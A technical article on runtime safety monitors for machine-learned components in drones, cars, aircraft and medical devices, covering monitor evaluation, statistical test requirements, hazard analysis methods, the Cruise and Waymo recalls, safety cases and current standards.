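| Image fault | Monitor | Unsafe areas rejected | Safe areas rejected | Reduction in hazard score | Extra time |
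|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted pixels | Simplest | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 | 2 s |
| Shifted pixels | Strictest | 82.1% | 26.7% | 0.053 | 42 s |
| Motion blur | Simplest | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 | 0.6 s |
| Motion blur | Strictest | 96.6% | 54.1% | 0.008 | 24 s |

With motion blur, the strictest monitor rejected nearly all the unsafe areas but made the landing almost no safer. It also rejected more than half of the safe areas, which could leave the drone with a worse landing site or only the parachute. An extra 42 seconds is also a long time for a drone in an emergency. But when the researchers altered the brightness of the images, a monitor of intermediate strictness lowered the hazard score slightly more than the simplest one.

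The paper that introduced the three metrics includes the same landing system. The monitor removed 80.5% of the hazard when scored on the candidate areas alone, but about a third when scored on where the drone actually landed.

### How many tests are enough

FAME's pedestrian monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulated drives, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of drives, the upper limit of the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3.6% and n = 100, this is 0.964¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5%, which is the interval's cut-off. At higher rates, a run of 100 drives without a false alarm would be even less likely. The shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials uses a 5% cut-off and gives 3.0%.

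By the same shortcut, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about three million to support one in a million. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

Recall is harder to measure because only runs in which the component fails count toward it. FAME's monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, which is compatible with a true recall from about 79% to 99%. If a component fails once in 1,000 runs, a team needs about 31,000 runs to collect 31 natural failures. Engineers therefore inject faults, although these may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

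The trials also have to be independent. Each runway appeared in 28 images on average, and Dario and colleagues kept images of the same runway together when they divided their training data because they are so similar. If all 2,212 test images were independent, the residual hazard of 10.5% would be accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points. If the images of each runway were so alike that they counted as one image, the margin would be almost 7 points. The true margin is somewhere in between.

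### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Measuring the component and the monitor separately and multiplying the results would save a lot of testing. Suppose a detector fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when someone's safety depends on the detector. If the monitor misses 5% of failures, the combined failure rate is one in 20,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate by direct testing would take 60,000 demands without a failure.

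The calculation is correct only if the 5% miss rate applies to the failures this detector produces. If the monitor misses half of them, the combined rate is one in 2,000, ten times the calculated rate.

Suppose low sun accounts for 1% of driving but half of the detector's failures. The monitor, which also uses a camera, misses 95% of failures in low sun and 4% at other times. A team that injects faults evenly across recorded drives will measure a miss rate of about 5%, but on the road the monitor will miss about half of the failures.

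In the runway experiment, the box monitor caught 20% of the network's errors on ordinary images. Under heavy noise, the network's error rate rose to 82%, and the monitor caught only 6% of errors. The monitor reads values from inside the network, so whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a monitor with its own sensor and no learned parts can have the same problem. In a driving simulator, they paired a learned driver with a conventional lidar monitor that brakes for obstacles. They tested the driver at five stages of its training, on 2,400 trips each, and left the monitor unchanged. To measure what the monitor prevented, they recorded each crash without it, then replayed the trip and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false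 alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the hazard.

Here are the results for two of the stages in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Earlier driver | Later driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevents | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later driver was safer without the monitor, but the car crashed more often when the two were combined. In training, the driver had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, and the remaining ones were harder for the monitor to prevent. A team that reused the monitor's old score for the later driver would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

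These simulated cars crashed every few kilometres, so the figures don't carry over to a finished product. Terrosi and colleagues present them only as proof that the effect can occur. Because it can, the team can't assume that a monitor's score still holds after retraining, and has to test the monitor and the component together again.

### When multiplying is allowed

Nuclear and aviation engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why two separately built programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will generally fail together more often than once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, so when one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one, and the other is more likely to fail too.

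They propose instead multiplying the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. A hard demand doesn't make imperfection more likely, because whether the channel contains such a fault doesn't depend on the demand. The product is an upper bound because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

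The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down. If assessors put the chance of a design fault in the simple system at 1% (an invented figure), the chance of both systems failing together is at most one in 100,000.

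For a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby add a term for shared parts:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

F is the component's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. If F is one in 10,000 hours and P is one in 1,000, then F × P is one in ten million hours. If a shared camera also causes an undetected failure once in a million hours, the total is 1.1 per million hours, nearly all of it from the camera. Reducing P tenfold would only lower the total to 1.01 per million hours.

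The method suits a short braking rule that engineers can verify completely, but not a monitor that is itself a neural network. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider it unlikely that a perfect or even possibly perfect learned model exists for any real application, because failures are easy to find. The box monitor has a recall of 20%, so it is certainly imperfect. P would therefore be 1, and the monitor would get no credit under the bound.

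Even with a simple monitor, assessors have to estimate F and P from evidence, and doubts about one can lead to doubts about the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, treat this dependence between beliefs as a separate difficulty. Safety standards address physical dependence between the learned component and the monitor. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards* (2020), the industrial standard IEC 61508 requires the two to be sufficiently independent. The paper recommends a system-level FMEA to find failures that have a common cause or spread from one to the other.

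### How much residual hazard is acceptable

In aviation, the limit comes from the safety assessment. A *quantitative safety objective* is the highest acceptable average probability of an event with harmful effects, and it gets stricter as the effects get worse. For a minor effect, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, the objective is one in 1,000 flight hours.

The maximum acceptable rate for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby derive this from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which adds up to about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, and none of these should occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of at most one in a billion hours. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or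 about 340,000 years.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works from a much milder objective down to a requirement for a neural network. The network looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and the system warns the pilot. The safety analysis allows it to miss a sign in at most one of 5,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system raises the alert if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image has a miss probability q and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

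P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At q = 0.124 the result is exactly the permitted one in 5,000. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the failure probability is about one in 20,000.

Missing one image in ten is acceptable in this calculation only because the misses are assumed to be independent. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. In the worst case, whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, and the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai responds that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic image sequences. This works if they verify the miss rate for whole taxi operations, because the rate for single images would not show whether misses occur in consecutive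 images.

Pai also calculates that the test needs 26,393 independent images. With that many, the chance that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than 0.012 is at most one in 1,000, according to a general statistical bound. Supporting the objective itself would take about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign. Pai says the current requirements are too optimistic because the method doesn't yet cover false detections.

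### What false alarms cost the operator

Littlewood and Rushby include false alarms in the total risk of a monitored system:

risk ≤ c₁ × (rate of undetected failures) + c₂ × (rate of false alarms)

Here c₁ and c₂ measure how bad one missed failure and one false alarm can be in the worst case. If a false alarm only sends the pilots to a checklist, c₂ is small and some false alarms are acceptable. If it triggers a drastic action, the monitor may have to be at least as reliable at avoiding false alarms as at catching failures.

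On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, c₂ was very high. The Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling violently. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The readings were real, but the monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so testing it against the specification would have found nothing wrong.

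A more common version of the problem occurs in road vehicles, where unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues describe such collisions as frequent in road tests of some automated vehicles. Their simulation left these collisions out, so its results probably overstate the monitor's benefit.

False alarms also affect how operators treat justified ones, and a more accurate component can make this problem worse. The three runway monitors together caught 48% of errors and rejected 39% of correct outputs. If developers cut the network's error rate from 20% to 2% and these two percentages stayed the same, 1,000 images would produce about 10 justified alarms and 382 false ones. The share of alarms that were justified would fall from about one in four to one in 40, giving pilots good reason to ignore them.

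Designers sometimes suppress alarms to avoid false ones, but this can also hide real problems. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer controlling the fuel transfer was giving correct commands, but they never reached the pumps. An independent device also monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the independent device always be able to trigger the warning.

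## Covering failures that nobody foresaw

Engineers can test a monitor only on failures they have injected or recorded. Injected failures usually come from the same hazard analysis as the monitor's rules, so a failure missing from the analysis is probably missing from the tests too. Researchers have had separate teams analyse the same system and compared their lists to find out how much a hazard analysis misses.

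### How much a hazard analysis leaves out

Two teams from two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into similar steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures were on both lists, and the teams gave them very different risk priority numbers.

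*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. Twenty-two incidents are too few for a precise figure, and staff don't report every error. But an omitted dose is an ordinary failure, and applying the HAZOP guide word "no" to "give the dose" would have identified it immediately.

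Two different methods can also produce lists of risks that overlap little. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other used SWIFT, a quicker method based on "what if" questions, and listed 61. Only 16 of the 72 FMEA risks had a full match on the SWIFT list, and 14 had a partial match. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match.

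The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both groups missed. Counting partial matches as half, the SWIFT group found 32% of the risks on the FMEA list. If it found the same share of all risks, its 61 risks are 32% of a total of about 190. The two groups together listed about 110, so they missed about 80. Biologists use the same method, *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. For the antibiotic teams, it gives an estimate of about 147 possible failures, and the teams together listed 83.

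These totals are probably too low. The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, but some risks are easy for everyone to spot and others are hard for everyone. Earlier investigations at the warfarin service had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists because the task diagram covered only what the service controlled.

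STPA is meant to find hazards that FMEA misses, and the evidence partly supports this. In Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, one analyst applied FMEA and another applied STPA to a car's collision avoidance system. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22. The paper's detailed mapping matches 13 of the FMEA hazards to 11 of the STPA hazards, which leaves 30 distinct hazards. FMEA found 19 of these and STPA found 22. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. Neither analyst found a hazard caused by human error, although the system warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver doesn't respond.

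Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. A fault tree works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven students each used all three techniques, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

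| Technique | Share of all listed safety requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 min |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 min |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 min |

The shares add up to 100%, so either no two techniques produced the same requirement or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The figures therefore measure each technique's output but don't show how much it missed. Per minute, the STPA groups listed only about 10% more requirements than the FMEA groups.

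The participants in these studies were mostly beginners with a few hours to work, and none of the systems was a neural network. Experienced engineers with several weeks would probably miss less. Still, a second analysis by different people using a different method seems more useful than refining the first. The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. The warfarin study shows that this test is limited, because teams can all omit the same things.

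### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a car industry standard, deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the design can't handle a situation. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person uses a crossing in daylight | Low sun hides a person from the camera |
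| Unknown | A new type of pushchair that the detector happens to recognise | Another car throws a person into the lane, and nobody has considered this |

Developers handle known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, adding a monitoring rule or restricting the ODD. Unknown ones are harder to handle because nobody can list them. Developers can try to discover them through stress tests before deployment or through events on the road. They can also add rules on dangerous effects or alarms for unfamiliar inputs, which work without a list.

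### Rules on effects

A car can fail to detect a person for too many reasons to list, but it can injure that person in only a few ways. A rule that monitors the effect, such as the lidar braking rule, can therefore cover causes that nobody has listed, although it triggers late.

Such a rule still covers only effects that somebody has listed. For example, if a motorway lane is closed for roadworks but empty, a car that enters it breaks no rule about distance to obstacles, even though there may be workers beyond the next bend.

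The collision of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can be done with effect rules and how a safety response can cause harm. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned reports on the crash from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines.

| Time from impact | Event |
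|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven car hits a woman in the next lane, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi begins to steer and brake |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over to the roadside |
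| 3.8 s | Its left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Two effect rules helped. By the time the robotaxi braked, its software was tracking the woman only intermittently, but it reacted to "occupied space" ahead whether or not that space contained a person. The car braked too late to matter much, losing only 0.5 mph before impact. According to Exponent's analysis, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the collision.

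The second rule reacted to wheel slip. The software never recognised that a person was trapped, but it detected that the wheels weren't moving the car as commanded and stopped the car. Without this rule, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

### When the response does the harm

Cruise had designed the pull-over as a safety measure to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software determined whether the car should pull over or stay where it was based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car pulled over because the software had registered a side impact.

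The choice of response therefore depended on the same perception that had just failed. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent reported that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so an FMEA that covered only broken components would have missed this hazard. Analysts using STPA could have found it by asking when the command "pull over" is unsafe, since one such case is while someone is under the car.

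Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary. It said in its filing that the defect could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". A rule limited to that case would be too narrow, because the next person might be caught in a door or against a wheel. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be underneath. A monitoring rule based on this could require the car to stay stationary after any detected contact until a remote operator confirms that nobody is touching the car or under it.

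This rule doesn't require the software to classify the collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the woman, so even a ten-second wait could have given them time to intervene. However, a stopped car may block traffic, and Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for that. A team writing such a rule has to decide in advance that a blocked lane is the lesser harm, and check for exceptions such as a fire or a car stopped on a railway crossing.

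### Alarms for the unfamiliar

OOD monitors need only the training data, not a list of hazards. The National Academies' report explains that they still miss some new objects because a network learns only the features that its training task requires. A network that has learned to tell buses from cars by size and shape may have no internal value that responds to flashing red lights. A school bus that has stopped to let children cross would then look to the network like any other bus, and a monitor that checks the network's internal values would not flag it. More varied training data make this less likely but can't rule it out.

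Engineers can test such an alarm by leaving a known type of object out of the training data. For example, they can train the network without e-scooters and then count how often the monitor flags them. Repeating this with other objects gives an estimated miss rate, but only for novelties that resemble the withheld objects.

An unfamiliarity alarm is also unreliable when the input looks ordinary and the network gives a confident wrong answer, as when FAME's detector labelled pedestrians as statues. The runway detector's OOD monitor also missed most of the detector's errors on ordinary images. A second kind of sensor may still expose such errors.

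Because many alarms will be false, a full stop is often the wrong response. The National Academies recommend that a car slow down and move closer to an object it can't identify, which may let the vision system recognise it. If the object is new and seems able to move, the car should keep well away.

### Searching before deployment

Developers can also look for unknown scenarios. The National Academies describe an approach in which the team catalogues scenarios for the whole operating domain, such as turning across a crossing or joining a motorway, and then varies conditions such as the weather or the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. The team can also change things that should make no difference. For example, one system that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, which swapping the backgrounds would reveal. Optimisation programs can search for inputs that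 fool the network.

The number of combinations limits this search. Ten conditions with five levels each give about 9.8 million combinations. At three minutes per run, as in the NASA taxiing experiments, one simulator would take 56 years to run them all. Testing every pair of levels takes a few dozen runs, but it can miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. The San Francisco collision needed a pedestrian stranded in the next lane, a driver who didn't brake and an impact that threw her into the robotaxi's path. Adaptive tools such as SYSAI select runs more efficiently, but they still vary only the conditions that someone has specified.

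Developers may also leave out a scenario because it seems absurd. When Quinn Emanuel asked about tracking a pedestrian through such an impact, Cruise staff used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". Koopman advises that developers' opinions about what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. One way to apply this is to have a separate test team choose the scenarios, with no developer veto.

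### Learning from events on the road

Some hazards are discovered only after a system enters service. In June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Its cars had entered closed construction zones in more than a dozen incidents, and the company paused its freeway service (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026).

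Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two software changes. One helps the cars avoid entering a construction zone, and the other detects that a car is already inside one. The second is a new rule that monitors an effect, so it could work even if the car entered because of a cue that nobody has thought of. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a zone. Waymo reported that all its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June. The filing includes no test results for the new function.

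A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,791 vehicles after an unoccupied car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. On faster roads, a car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would not have solved this problem, because the failure was in the car's response rather than its detection. In the interim, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA (2026). A team can often restrict the ODD like this within days, while it works on a more precise rule.

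Another recall concerned a hazard that, like the omitted doses, was not obscure. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some cars stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The missing condition, that the car stays stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in, is easy to write with the "until" operator.

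Field events reveal hazards that no one predicted, but someone may be hurt before the rule exists. The method also depends on complete reports, because other companies can't write a rule against a danger that a report leaves out. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal regulator did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and said it did so partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting.

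### Estimating what is still unseen

A record of past failures can show how often to expect something new. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking work in the Second World War, uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once:

P(next failure is of a new type) ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of recorded failures and n₁ is the number of types seen once. If 1,000 recorded failures include 12 types seen only once, the estimate is 12 / 1,000, or 1.2%. The reasoning is the same as picking one of the 1,000 records at random and treating it as the next failure. Its type is missing from the other 999 records only if it is one of the 12 types seen once.

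The estimate has a standard error of about √(n₁ + 2n₂) / N, where n₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If n₂ is six, the standard error is √24 / 1,000, or about 0.5 percentage points. The true chance is then probably between 0.2% and 2.2%.

If a fleet has another 500 failures, about six of them should be of types it has never recorded. The formula does not show how harmful those six will be. It also can't show how many unrecorded types remain, because a 1.2% chance could come from one unseen type or from hundreds of very rare ones.

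The estimate depends on how the team defines a type of failure. If it counts every missed pedestrian as one type, it will find few types that occurred only once. If it separates them by clothing, weather and street, almost every failure will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. A sensible definition is that two failures differ in type if they need different rules or design changes.

The records also have to be complete. Failures that nobody noticed are missing from them, and these may include many of the unknown types. The failures must also be independent. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 records describe the same failure, which happened only on one foggy night. If we count those records as one event, the failure becomes a thirteenth type seen once, and the estimate rises to 13 / 601, or 2.2%.

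Finally, the formula works only if the next failure comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. Suppose all 1,000 failures happened in cities and the fleet then starts to use motorways. If a fifth of its failures now happen on motorways, and 30% of those are of new types, the chance that the next failure is new is 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 7%. The city records contain no information about the 30%, so the formula would still give 1.2%. A new season, a new sensor or a retrained network can have the same effect.

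A team can check for such changes by keeping its failure records in date order, calculating the estimate from the first 800 failures, and counting the new types among the next 200. If the estimate was 1.2%, the team should find two or three new types. If it finds ten, conditions have probably changed, and the team should start a new count and restrict the ODD until it understands the new failures.

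## Justifying the rules to an assessor and keeping them current

Before a team puts its rules into service, it must convince an assessor, who may work for a regulator, a certification company or an independent department of the manufacturer. The assessor did not take part in the hazard analysis and has no time to repeat it, so the team writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the National Academies, UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for every claim in the case.

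The core of a runtime monitor's safety case is a trace from each hazard to a rule, a threshold, a response and a test. An assessor can follow it forwards to look for uncovered hazards. Engineers who find an unexplained number in the software can follow the trace backwards to learn whether they can change it.

### One complete trace

This is how the trace might look for the lidar braking rule, with the figures from the earlier example.

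| Step | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Car moves towards a person with too little road left to stop | STPA and FMEA worksheets |
| Causes covered | Detector misses the person, assigns the wrong class, changes the label repeatedly or reports late | FMEA rows that refer to this rule |
| Safety property | Car can always stop before it reaches an object in its path | Review by the hazard analysis team |
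| Rule | G(d − (0.3v + v²/14) > 5), with d from lidar | Translation back into English, and runs on labelled recordings |
| Threshold | 23 m at 50 km/h on a dry road, 33 m on a wet one | Brake tests, lidar error measurements and the calculation of the 5 m margin |
| Response | Full braking, with deceleration above 6 m/s² within 0.3 s | Track tests with false lidar readings |
| Test of the whole chain | Car stops for a dummy while engineers suppress the detector's output | Results for each speed and road condition, with false alarms from ordinary drives |
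| Remaining risk | Person steps out too close for the car to stop | Lower speed limit beside parked vehicles |

The trace should also record the assumptions behind each number. Suppose the team measured the deceleration of 7 m/s² on new tyres, and worn tyres achieve only 6 m/s². The stopping distance at 50 km/h grows from 17.9 m to 20.2 m, and the margin shrinks from 5 m to 2.7 m. To discover this, an assessor needs the brake test report as well as the 23 m figure, so that they can ask which tyres the car had.

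A hazard without a monitor also needs an entry, with a reason the assessor can check. The accumulated delays in the STPA example have no monitor because an alarm would come too late, so their entry should point to the time budget used instead of a monitor. When the detector mistakes a poster for a person, the reason is that braking is itself the harm, and the entry should point to the radar confirmation. Saying that a hazard is unlikely is a weak reason unless the team can explain how it knows.

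### Independence and the safety rating

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for cars. Both grade safety functions by how much risk they have to remove. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and ISO 26262 uses automotive levels (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. Functions rated "quality management" (QM), the grade below A, need only ordinary good engineering.

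These grades are hard for a learned component to meet because the standards expect engineers to trace each requirement to the code and to base tests on the code's internal structure. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that such a component cannot directly meet the standards. The most familiar of their solutions is to add a monitor. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, it takes over the original SIL or ASIL, and the team can treat the learned component as not safety-related.

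To show independence, the team has to look for common causes, where one event disables both parts, and for cascading failures, where a fault in one part spreads to the other. A system-level FMEA of the pedestrian example might include these rows.

| Shared item | How both could fail | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A voltage drop stops the detector and the monitor | Separate supply for the monitor |
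| Processor | The detector uses too much computing time and delays the monitor | Separate processor, or guaranteed time for the monitor |
| Data network | Extra messages delay the lidar readings | Dedicated connection |
| Sensor | Low sun blinds the camera that both use | Lidar for the monitor |
| Brakes | A brake fault defeats both the planner and the monitor | Brakes developed to the full rating, since a second set is impractical |

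Separate hardware does not make a monitor independent if it relies on the detector for its information. FAME's pedestrian rule could run on its own processor with its own power supply, but it reads the network's labels and confidence scores, so it has nothing to check when the network labels a person as a statue. A worksheet that lists only power, processors and cables would miss this dependence. Aviation guidance is more direct. When designers duplicate a function to make it more reliable, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants them to check that the two parts' errors are uncorrelated.

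Yang and Wang propose pairing a learned component that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor developed only to ASIL B, which costs less than developing the monitor to ASIL D. ISO 26262 allows a team to split an ASIL D requirement between two independent elements, as D and QM, C and A, or B and B. If the monitor is rated B, the learned component must also meet ASIL B, which the team was trying to avoid having to prove. Only the split into D and QM leaves the learned component without an ASIL, and it requires the monitor to meet ASIL D, as in Morikawa and Matsubara's scheme.

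The lower rating also applies only to hazards that the monitor covers. The lidar rule makes the car brake when the detector misses a person. It can't stop the car from braking hard for a poster, so the detector is still safety-related for that hazard. The team needs a second mechanism, such as a limit on how hard the planner may brake without confirmation from another sensor.

### What standards and regulators ask for now

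Of the main documents in the four fields, EASA's guidance calls most directly for runtime monitoring of a learned component. The others mostly require developers to control the risk and let them decide whether to use a monitor to do so.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers the limits of a design that has no fault. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both to AI. It leaves the hazard analysis to the other two standards. It also sets no detailed requirements for the product or the development process, because applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Developers have to build an assurance argument for their own project. The document also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, including a neural network that monitors another.

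A chapter on operation covers technical safety measures, field data, retraining and renewed approval. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* describes this chapter as mandating continuous safety monitoring, which consists of collecting field data, detecting anomalies and managing software updates. Such monitoring supervises a fleet over weeks or months and does not replace a rule that has to brake a car within a second. The document containing this chapter may soon change, since ISO moved it in February 2026 to the stage for standards due for revision.

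**Aviation.** EASA's March 2024 concept paper asks applicants to build in three checks during operation: that inputs stay within the ODD, outputs stay within the expected performance limits, and the component's confidence stays high enough. The first check covers both the range and the distribution of the inputs. For example, every approach to a runway might be within the permitted angles, but if nearly all are close to the upper limit, the training data may no longer represent the flights. When an input is outside the ODD, the system needs another way to keep the operation safe.

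EASA acknowledges that these limits are much harder to check for images than for simple measurements, and suggests using out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. The runway experiments show that such detectors can miss a lot, so fitting one could satisfy EASA's request without reliably checking the limits.

Under the guidance, applicants should also use their test results to estimate conservatively, for the safety assessment, how often each failure mode occurs. The estimate should allow for the gap between performance on the development data and on new data. If a detector misses 2% of signs in development and could miss one percentage point more on new data, the assessment should assume 3%. EASA cautions that such figures are averages, so a team still has to find the conditions in which the error rate is much higher.

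For now, EASA won't accept learned components at the two highest development assurance levels for airborne equipment, which apply to the most dangerous failures. Applicants can use its concept paper as guidance until binding rules exist. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in November 2025, and issued a draft third issue of the concept paper, in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning and operations without a human present, and was open for comment until August. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a further proposal planned for 2026 would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

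**Medical devices.** ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires almost the same trace as above. For each hazard, the manufacturer's file must link to the risk analysis, the control measures, the proof that they work and a judgement of the remaining risk. Under the standard, a manufacturer should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. For an insulin pump, a small reservoir that limits the largest possible overdose is a design measure, and a monitor that stops the pump when glucose is very low is a protective measure. The manufacturer decides whether to use a monitor, but must check that it creates no new hazard, such as the false alarms that led to unneeded insulin doses in the simulations.

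The US Food and Drug Administration has concentrated on changes to AI-enabled devices. Its guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, final since December 2024, lets a manufacturer get specified future changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. A separate draft guidance from January 2025 treats monitoring a device's performance after sale as one possible way to control risk. Neither document requires every device to have a runtime monitor.

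**Industrial control.** Morikawa and Matsubara note that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 discourages using AI to correct faults, which is another reason to keep the monitor conventional. A newer technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers both AI inside a safety function and a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. The second arrangement is the Simplex idea. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. According to ISO/IEC, a more formal successor in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development, and comments on the committee draft of its part on example applications closed in April 2026.

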